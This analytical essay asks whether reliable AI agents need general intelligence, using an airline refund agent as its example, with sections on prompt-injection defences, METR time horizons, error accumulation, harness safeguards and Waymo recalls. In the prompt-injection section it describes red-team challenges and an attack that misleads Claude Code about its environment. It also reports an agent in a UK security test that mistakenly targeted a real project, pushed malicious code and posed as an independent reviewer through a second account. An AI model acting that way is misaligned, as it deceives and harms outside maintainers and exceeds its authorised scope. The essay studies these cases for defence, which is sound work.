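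Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of defences that track where data came from. They note that CaMeL's developers found the same case and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. They also cite failures in two other systems, but these are weaker evidence. In at least one of those failures, an agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack.

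A refund agent's normal job is to pay out money based on what strangers write. For an ordinary cancelled flight, the agent can ignore the passenger's story and check the flight's status. By paying only on its own records, the airline can stop liars without having to judge who is lying. The hospital claim is harder, because the airline may have no record of what happened to the money after the agency went bankrupt. If the airline forbids payments based on the passenger's evidence, it will reject her claim even if she is honest, but if it allows them, it will also pay liars who send convincing letters.

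In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison quotes a rule from a 2025 paper on design patterns for secure agents. The rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. If the refund agent followed this rule strictly, it could never pay a claim based on a passenger's evidence, and weighing such evidence is much of what an experienced clerk does.

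The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts outgoing network requests. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, approves of it because it appears to work by fixed rules that injected text can't override. But OpenAI warns that injected text can still affect the accuracy of a response. Huttmann considers removing one of the three a temporary solution, because an agent as useful as a person would need them all.

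A more intelligent agent would have an advantage with the hospital claim because it might notice that the letter is dated after the agency closed, or think of asking the official handling the bankruptcy. But, as with the jammed barometer, even a more intelligent agent can't distinguish two cases that look identical, so its intelligence helps here only by finding more evidence.

### Whether more capable models resist better

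A highly capable AI system can still fail against hostile input. The Go program KataGo plays at a superhuman level, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that the opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. Human amateurs could beat this opponent, but it led KataGo into serious blunders. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and newly trained opponents overcame all of them.

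These results are a problem for the narrow-robustness view, because engineers could not remove the weakness even in Go, which has fixed rules and a complete list of legal moves. They also show that a system can play very well on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit almost every time. A supporter of the general-intelligence view could argue that skill at Go is not general intelligence, and that the amateurs, who do have general intelligence, were not fooled.

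Language models have become much harder to attack with injected instructions. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against obeying emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The result is impressive, but an assistant that ignored every email would also have passed.

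Anthropic then commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its newer models in its coding agent, Claude Code. The models ran in "auto mode", where a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Opus 5 as the company's "least prompt injectable model yet".

The two tests used different attacks and harnesses, so they don't show how fast attacks' success rate has fallen between generations. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of all possible scenarios, a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 4 per cent on new ones. Willison calls 99 per cent a failing grade in security because attackers keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least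 one of 100 attempts will succeed.

Later in August, Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, which he claimed worked 80 per cent of the time. Willison first presented it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never obeyed a malicious instruction. Its environment misled it about what it was running, so it did something harmful during what looked like an ordinary step. In a few runs the model detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

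Rehberger's attack is one case, and he reported the success rate himself, but it fits the distinction between obeying a text and believing it. Training and classifiers seem to have made agents much less likely to follow commands in what they read, though an attacker can still succeed by misleading an agent about its situation.

More capable models can also make better attackers. During a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 mistakenly targeted a real software project. It tried to persuade the maintainers to accept malicious code, and created a second account to pose as someone who had independently reviewed it. Someone recognised the malware and publicly warned the maintainers, and the attempt failed. If the people writing to an airline's agent also have better models, the airline may not lose less money even when its agent becomes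 harder to fool.

### People fall for fraud as well

Willison suspected only that AGI is necessary for reliability. One reply to him is that people are generally intelligent and still fall for fraud, so AGI would not solve gullibility. This counts against the claim that AGI is sufficient for reliability, which Willison did not make.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous actions by an agent. It paid 1,053 testers to use a coding agent that regularly asked permission to act, and at one point it replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. However, Anthropic sells auto mode, and the testers may have had little of their own at risk. Willison found the result believable because people who have to approve something every few steps stop paying attention. The study is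 better evidence that people supervise agents poorly than that they are easily deceived.

Airlines don't require clerks who can never be fooled, which raises the question of what standard an agent should meet. A clerk who pays a forged claim is likely to look harder at a similar one later that day. Clerks also differ, so a letter that fools one may not fool the next, whereas copies of one model tend to share weaknesses. An attacker may also be able to practise on the same model in private before writing to the airline.

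These human advantages come from memory, variety and the habit of asking a colleague, and none of them requires the ability to do every kind of intellectual work. Engineers could give an agent some of the same advantages by keeping a record of past frauds, flagging letters that resemble one another, and having a model from another company review large claims. These measures would make repeated fraud harder, though a new and convincing lie could still succeed once.

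## Long tasks and accumulating errors

Even if every passenger were honest, an agent could fail because a job has many steps. An ordinary refund takes a few tool calls, but the hospital claim might take a hundred, including some to send letters to the official handling the travel agency's bankruptcy. A mistake in any of these calls could lead to a wrong payment.

An argument associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun suggests that language models will always be bad at long jobs. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the job. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is

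P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step job 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish a 100-step job 90 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step job 37 per cent of the time.

The same formula also gives a reason for optimism, because small gains in accuracy per step let an agent complete much longer tasks. The number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. The gain of 0.9 percentage points looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible at the same success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from this effect.

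The formula assumes that the agent can't recover from an error, and that the chance of an error at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others.

Agents can recover from some errors. If the refund agent mistypes a booking reference, the lookup fails and the agent can try again, but if it pays the wrong card, it may not get the money back. Suppose the agent errs on 1 per cent of steps but catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Then only 0.1 per cent of steps cause lasting damage, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time instead of 37 per cent, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

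Errors also cluster. Suppose the agent never errs on half of all claims and is right 98 per cent of the time per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99 per cent, but it finishes 57 per cent of 100-step claims, more than if its errors were spread evenly, because they fall on claims it would probably have failed anyway. Clustering within a single claim can lower the completion rate if one error makes the next more likely.

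### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known data on how success falls with length come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

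S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which S(t) is 0.5. Its 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which S(t) is 0.8.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, which means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. It will usually finish them several times faster than a person.

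AI agents' time horizons have grown quickly. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show where it would fail. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

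In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The success rate for these tasks is presumably the usual 50 per cent.

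Several of METR's own cautions matter to anyone who wants to delegate long jobs:

- In its notes on the suite it used from January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledges that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The rest were estimates.
- The result depends on the statistics. METR (2026) describes how fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.
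- Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. A note by one of the method's main developers, published by METR (2026), puts them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software.
- The tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and no other people to deal with. The human times are those of a new hire or freelancer, who knows nothing of the background.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

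The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, similarly reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's real internal research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The hospital claim resembles those messy tasks more than it does METR's original suite.

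An airline also couldn't use an agent that fails half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph with a 50 per cent threshold "does not address reliable performance". METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, but not a 99 per cent one. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who needs the figure has to calculate it from a theory of how agents fail.

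### A half-life for agents

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed the simplest such theory. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The compounding argument also applies when task length is measured in minutes instead of steps. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work.

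Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. The model therefore makes the testable prediction that every agent's 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. By the same calculation, its 99 per cent horizon should be about one sixty-ninth of its 50 per cent horizon.

The figures below are METR's original estimates. Ord's paper reports those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports those for o3 and GPT-5.

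| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | any | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

All four ratios are lower than the half-life model predicts, and they fall as the AI models improve. Ord considered 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the half-life model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one. Between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80 per cent horizon less than doubled.

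Part of the gap for Opus 4.5 may be noise. The lower bound of METR's confidence interval for the model's 50 per cent horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes, which would make the ratio 0.25. The model's 80 per cent horizon also seems to have been longer on METR's later suite, at 42 minutes. Even that is only 0.15 of the original 50 per cent figure, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Another explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

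S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s is a time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. If κ is below 1, the rate falls over time. If κ is above 1, it rises, as it does for a part that wears out. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For people, κ was about 0.37. Newer models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

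This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose ratio of 0.09 implies a κ of about 0.48, much closer to a person's. But Hamilton's fit to all the model's results gave an ordinary κ.

Differences in difficulty between tasks may better explain the low ratios. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half the tasks and 50 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 80 per cent horizon is 22 minutes and its 50 per cent horizon is 2 hours 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. Its overall failure rate seems to fall with task length only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks within the first hour or two.

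In METR's results, tasks of similar length vary in difficulty for AI agents. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every task, six runs would have had the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks. Analysts disagree about how much this variation matters. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calculated an 80 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes for what seems to be Opus 4.5 on a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes on a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own statistical model gives 80 per cent horizons for recent AI models that are twice as long as METR's estimates.

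*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish a falling failure rate from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Running each task twice might distinguish them. If an agent fails at a constant rate within a task, its chance of succeeding on both runs is the same as its chance of succeeding on one run if the task were twice as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so the task length at which both runs succeed half the time should be exactly half the ordinary 50 per cent horizon. It should be less than half if the failure rate falls during a task, and more than half if the rate rises.

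In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. The five strongest models in the older release appeared to have a rising one. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five models that allowed the strictest comparison, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also requires long tasks to be as varied in difficulty as short ones. And a rising rate might only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does. Ord's change of mind therefore looks premature, although his original model doesn't fit the combined data either.

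The airline would act differently on each explanation. If agents fail early or not at all, a clerk could check the first stage of a claim and leave the rest to the agent. If mistakes build up, the clerk should check it again near the end. If some claims are much harder than others, the airline needs to recognise them before delegating them.

The choice of curve matters even more at high success rates. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the half-life model gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99 per cent horizon some 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does, and that both curves fit the data about equally well. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

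People seem to do better on long tasks than they would if their failure rate were constant. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on only 0.4 per cent of 12-hour tasks (Ord gives 6.25, apparently by mistake), but they succeeded on more than 20 per cent. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He acknowledges that the graph combines results from people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

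### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the information they needed, so the only difficulty left was carrying out a long series of simple steps. Accuracy at each step fell as the series went on, and the length of the text the models had to read did not fully explain the drop. Models made more errors when the record of earlier steps contained their own errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed the effect, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

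Self-conditioning makes long jobs harder than they would be if errors were independent. If an agent's per-step accuracy drops from 99 to 97 per cent halfway through a 100-step job, its chance of finishing without an error falls from 37 to 13 per cent. The result also suggests a remedy that doesn't need a better model. The harness could drop failed attempts from the record and start the next stage with only confirmed facts, such as the flight number and the fare. This would not help if the harness had confirmed the wrong fare.

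Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail in a consistent direction or at random. They used a standard way to divide errors. Suppose the correct refund is $400. One agent always pays $380. Another pays $380 half the time and $420 the other half, so it is right on average. Both have the same mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

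The first agent's 400 is all bias (20²), and the second agent's is all variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", so the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1.

In all the tasks and leading models the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and the researchers conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence. This is evidence against the hope that larger models will become consistent on long tasks without further work. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise even as total error falls. For example, if an agent stops underpaying everyone by $20 but still makes a few random mistakes, it becomes more incoherent even though it is more accurate.

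If an agent's errors vary from run to run, engineers can catch many of them by running it several times and comparing the answers. This doesn't work when the agent makes the same mistake every time, because the answers will all be wrong in the same way.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that uses this kind of comparison at every step. MAKER was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. An agent with 99 per cent accuracy per move would have essentially no chance of finishing.

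MAKER divides the puzzle into single moves and gives each one to a fresh agent, which needs only the current position and the rules for choosing the next move. Earlier errors can't accumulate in the agent's input because it contains no long history. The system generates several answers for each move and counts each answer as a vote, stopping when one is k votes ahead of any other.

A lead of k is a strong safeguard if the votes are independent. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the first is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

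1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is right 99 per cent of the time, a lead of k votes gives odds of 99^k to 1 in favour of the right answer. A lead of three gives odds of about 970,000 to 1 at each move and a 34 per cent chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance to 99 per cent, but requires roughly a third more model calls.

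The actual run used a lead of three and finished without an error, either by luck or, more probably, because the model was right more than 99 per cent of the time. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, so those rounds accounted for most of the calls to the language model. The run still took more than three million calls to solve a puzzle that a short conventional program solves perfectly.

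A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that errors on those moves were not independent. MAKER also uses "red-flagging", which discards answers with signs of trouble, such as unusual length or the wrong format. Discarding these answers matters because voting can make a shared error more likely to be chosen. If 60 per cent of votes on a move favour the same wrong answer, that answer is chosen 77 per cent of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and 84 per cent when a lead of four is required.

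The result refutes the claim that errors must overwhelm a language model in any sufficiently long task. It is evidence for the narrow-robustness view, because the engineers achieved near-perfect reliability by arranging calls to a model that was not that reliable on its own. But the method works only if someone knows beforehand how to divide the job into small steps, and if software can compare the answers to tell when two votes agree.

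Some of a refund agent's work meets these conditions. The harness could ask the model five times for the booking reference in a message and compare the answers before looking anything up. It couldn't do this for the whole hospital claim, because nobody knows the steps until the first replies arrive. Two sensible letters to the bankruptcy official might have no sentences in common, so the harness would need another model to decide whether they count as the same vote. If the passenger's letter is a convincing forgery, the model may accept it every time.

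METR makes a similar distinction in its definition of a long task. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The moves in the Towers of Hanoi have to be made in order, but choosing each one requires knowing only the current position, so even a puzzle with many moves is not a long task by METR's definition.

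### An argument from computational complexity

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models can't do some tasks, however well they are trained, because the tasks require too much computation. To produce one word of output, a standard language model performs a number of operations that grows roughly with the square of the length of its input. Some problems need more operations than that. If a problem of size 1,000 takes a billion operations (1,000³) and the model performs only a few million before it answers, it can't have done the calculation. Sikka and Sikka conclude that beyond a certain complexity, language models and agents built on them can neither carry out tasks nor verify that someone else has done so correctly.

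The premise about a single pass through the model is sound, but an agent can make many passes. It can write out intermediate results and use them in the next pass, so each word adds computation. It can also write a program and have the harness run it. The refund agent, for example, can use a tool to multiply large tables of numbers exactly instead of working through them in its own output. Some problems, such as checking every possible route through hundreds of cities, would still take longer than any realistic time limit allows.

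People and conventional computers can't solve those problems either. An AGI with the same time and hardware would face the same limit, so the argument is no reason to wait for AGI. It also doesn't apply to most failures in this section. No step in a refund claim requires anything like a billion operations of reasoning, and the agents in METR's tests sometimes fail tasks they complete on another run.

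Related proofs show that every language model must give false answers to some questions, typically by constructing, for any given model, a question it gets wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that such questions exist but argues that they can be so rare in practice that they hardly matter. This is a good argument for an airline whose passengers are honest, but a weaker one if a fraudster looks for the rare messages that the model answers falsely.

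## Making an agent reliable by limiting what it does

An airline doesn't have to trust its refund agent's judgement if the software around the model limits what the agent can do. This is the narrow-robustness view at its strongest. Its supporters can accept that the model is easily fooled and sometimes wrong, and still claim that the whole system of model, harness and clerks will pay the right people nearly every time.

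### Limits on the refund agent

The airline first defines an operating domain, the tasks and conditions the agent is meant to handle. For example, the agent might handle only tickets that the airline sold itself, for flights it cancelled in the past 90 days, with fares up to $500. Software can check these conditions in the booking system before the model does anything, and send claims that don't meet them to a clerk.

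The harness then verifies each action. When the model outputs a request to refund $400 on a booking, the harness looks up the flight's status, recalculates the refund from the fare, and confirms that nobody has already refunded the ticket. These checks are much easier than handling the conversation that led to the request, and they don't depend on anything the passenger wrote. Where the airline has no record to check, the harness can run the model several times and compare the answers, as MAKER did with the Towers of Hanoi.

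Permissions limit the loss when a check fails. The agent can look up only the bookings of the passenger who is writing, and can send refunds only to the card used to buy the ticket. To stop a thief from making many small claims, the airline also allows only one refund per ticket and caps total refunds at $20,000 a day. These limits hold even if the agent obeys every fraudster who writes in. Designs such as CaMeL add rules about which text may influence a payment.

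Some mistakes will still get through, so the airline makes actions reversible where it can. If the harness holds each payment for 24 hours, a clerk who spots a wrong one can cancel it. The harness can also hold the passenger's seat until the refund goes through. But nobody can unsend an email that reveals another passenger's address, so a clerk should approve that kind of action beforehand.

Finally, the agent hands the case to a clerk when it is unsure. A simple rule or a second model can make this decision based on the agent's stated confidence, the size of the payment, or disagreement between repeated runs.

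### The arithmetic of handing over

Suppose the agent would fail on 100 of every 1,000 requests. The gate defers 200 requests to clerks, and 80 of the 100 failures are among them. The agent acts on the other 800 and gets 20 wrong, so its failure rate falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent. In general,

failure rate after the gate = e(1 − c) / (1 − d)

where e is the failure rate without a gate, c is the share of failures the gate catches, and d is the share of requests it defers. A gate that deferred 200 requests at random would catch only 20 failures and leave 80 among 800, which is still 10 per cent. The gate helps only if c is larger than d.

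Clerks make mistakes too. If they get 2 per cent of the deferred requests wrong, the airline has 24 failures in 1,000 instead of 20.

How often an agent should defer to a person depends on how much a failure costs. If a clerk's time costs $8 per claim and a wrong payment loses $400, the airline should send the clerk any claim that the agent has more than a 2 per cent chance of getting wrong (8/400), assuming the clerk gets it right. The Princeton results suggest that an agent's own confidence predicts its failures poorly, so catching 80 per cent of failures by deferring 20 per cent of requests would require better signals.

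The gate may also receive requests unlike those its engineers tuned it on. Suppose the airline buys a smaller rival, and a tenth of its requests now concern the rival's tickets, which follow different fare rules. These requests look ordinary, so the agent applies the wrong rules with full confidence and fails on 60 of every 100 of them. The gate does no better than chance at picking out the failures.

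| | Requests | Would fail | Deferred | Failures caught | Failures left | Failure rate of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tickets | 900 | 90 | 180 | 72 | 18 | 2.5% (of 720) |
| Rival's tickets | 100 | 60 | 10 | 6 | 54 | 60% (of 90) |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 190 | 78 | 72 | 8.9% (of 810) |

A tenth of the requests has removed most of the gate's benefit. The number of deferrals has fallen slightly, so a manager who watches that number would think the agent was working well. One remedy is for clerks to check a random sample of completed payments. In a sample of 50, they should find about four mistakes instead of the usual one. The agent has already made these payments, so the airline also needs to be able to reverse them.

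### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Carmakers have used these methods for years. They call the operating domain the "operational design domain", a term from the engineering association SAE's standard J3016. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the standard's definition, which covers the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include the weather, the area, the time of day, and whether certain kinds of traffic or road are present. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, used almost the same wording in a letter to the robotaxi company Waymo.

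SAE also grades automation by level. According to the international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a Level 4 car needs no human driver within its domain, and a Level 5 car's domain is unlimited. The view that reliable agents require general intelligence concerns the equivalent of Level 5, while its opponents propose the equivalent of Level 4.

Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in five metropolitan areas. They had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, than Waymo estimates human drivers with an average crash rate would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo counts all of its cars' crashes, regardless of fault.

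The 82 per cent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 1,026 for human drivers and 185 for Waymo over the same distance. That is one every 260,000 miles for human drivers and one every 1.5 million miles for Waymo. The figure for serious injuries is less certain. By March, after 220 million miles, Waymo had about three such crashes, when human drivers would have been expected to have 50, a reduction of 94 per cent. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 per cent, allowing only for chance.

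Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer-reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. It also cites analysts who object that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are hard to assess from these data. Waymo has said its human benchmarks cover surface streets, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars perform on freeways.

Even with these limits, Waymo's record is the best evidence for the narrow-robustness view. Its cars are nowhere near general intelligence, yet inside their domain they seem to injure far fewer people than human drivers do, even though no engineer could list every traffic situation they might face.

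Waymo cars can also request help from remote staff when the software is uncertain what to do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights at the same time that they overwhelmed the staff, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). Stalled cars contributed to gridlock. An airline could have the same problem if thousands of unusual claims arrived in one afternoon after a storm and the gate sent most of them to the same few clerks.

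### Where the cars failed

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account. The water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It had no permanent fix, so it limited where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood.

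The following month, cars got stuck in floods in Atlanta. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that the storm had flooded streets before forecasters sent a flash flood advisory. Waymo's weather monitoring did not rely only on official alerts, but the new limits still had not kept the cars out of the water. One passenger said her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking area. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict, and Waymo did not answer.

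On one day in May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software, made more remote assistance available in construction zones, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

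Incidents continued after the fix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action.

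School buses are a similar case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of cars that had stopped for a school bus but then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Regulators have since asked whether the software update worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

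Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so its injury figures don't include them. A system can have an excellent record on the harm its operator measures and still fail repeatedly in situations that could cause a disaster. An airline would miss similar failures if it counted only wrong payments and not the times its agent paid without checking who was asking.

### The march of nines

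Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, thinks AI agents face the same slow progress as self-driving cars. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had taken a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, and that the technology was still not finished. A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, 99 per cent is two nines, and 99.9 per cent is three. Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

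For an airline handling 10,000 requests, the second nine prevents 900 failures, the third prevents 90 and the fourth prevents 9, though each takes the same effort. Karpathy recalls that Tesla gained two or perhaps three nines in his five years there. At that pace, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time would need another three to five years to reach 99.9 per cent, and seven to ten to reach 99.999 per cent. He is giving rough numbers from memory, and nobody knows whether agents will improve as fast as self-driving cars did.

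Karpathy infers that this will be "the decade of agents" rather than the year of agents. He expects progress to be slow wherever mistakes can do a lot of damage, including in serious software, where one error could leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel objected that self-driving engineers had to build perception and common sense from scratch, while language models come with much of both, so moving an agent to a new kind of work might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because language models still have many gaps, but he agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical.

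He also suggested that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in one sense, because it doesn't come as a by-product of a more general one. That slightly favours the general-intelligence view. But an airline can gain 0.6 of a nine (log₁₀ 4) without a better model by using the gate that cut failures from 10 to 2.5 per cent, as long as the requests stay familiar.

Karpathy suspects that robotaxi companies have done something like this with remote staff. He thinks that instead of removing drivers, they have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

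### How fallible people become reliable

Human organisations also have to get reliable work out of fallible staff. By Waymo's benchmark, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would be in an injury-causing crash about once every 20 years, whoever is at fault. People are much less reliable at some kinds of checking. In Anthropic's test of people supervising a coding agent, 86 per cent failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command.

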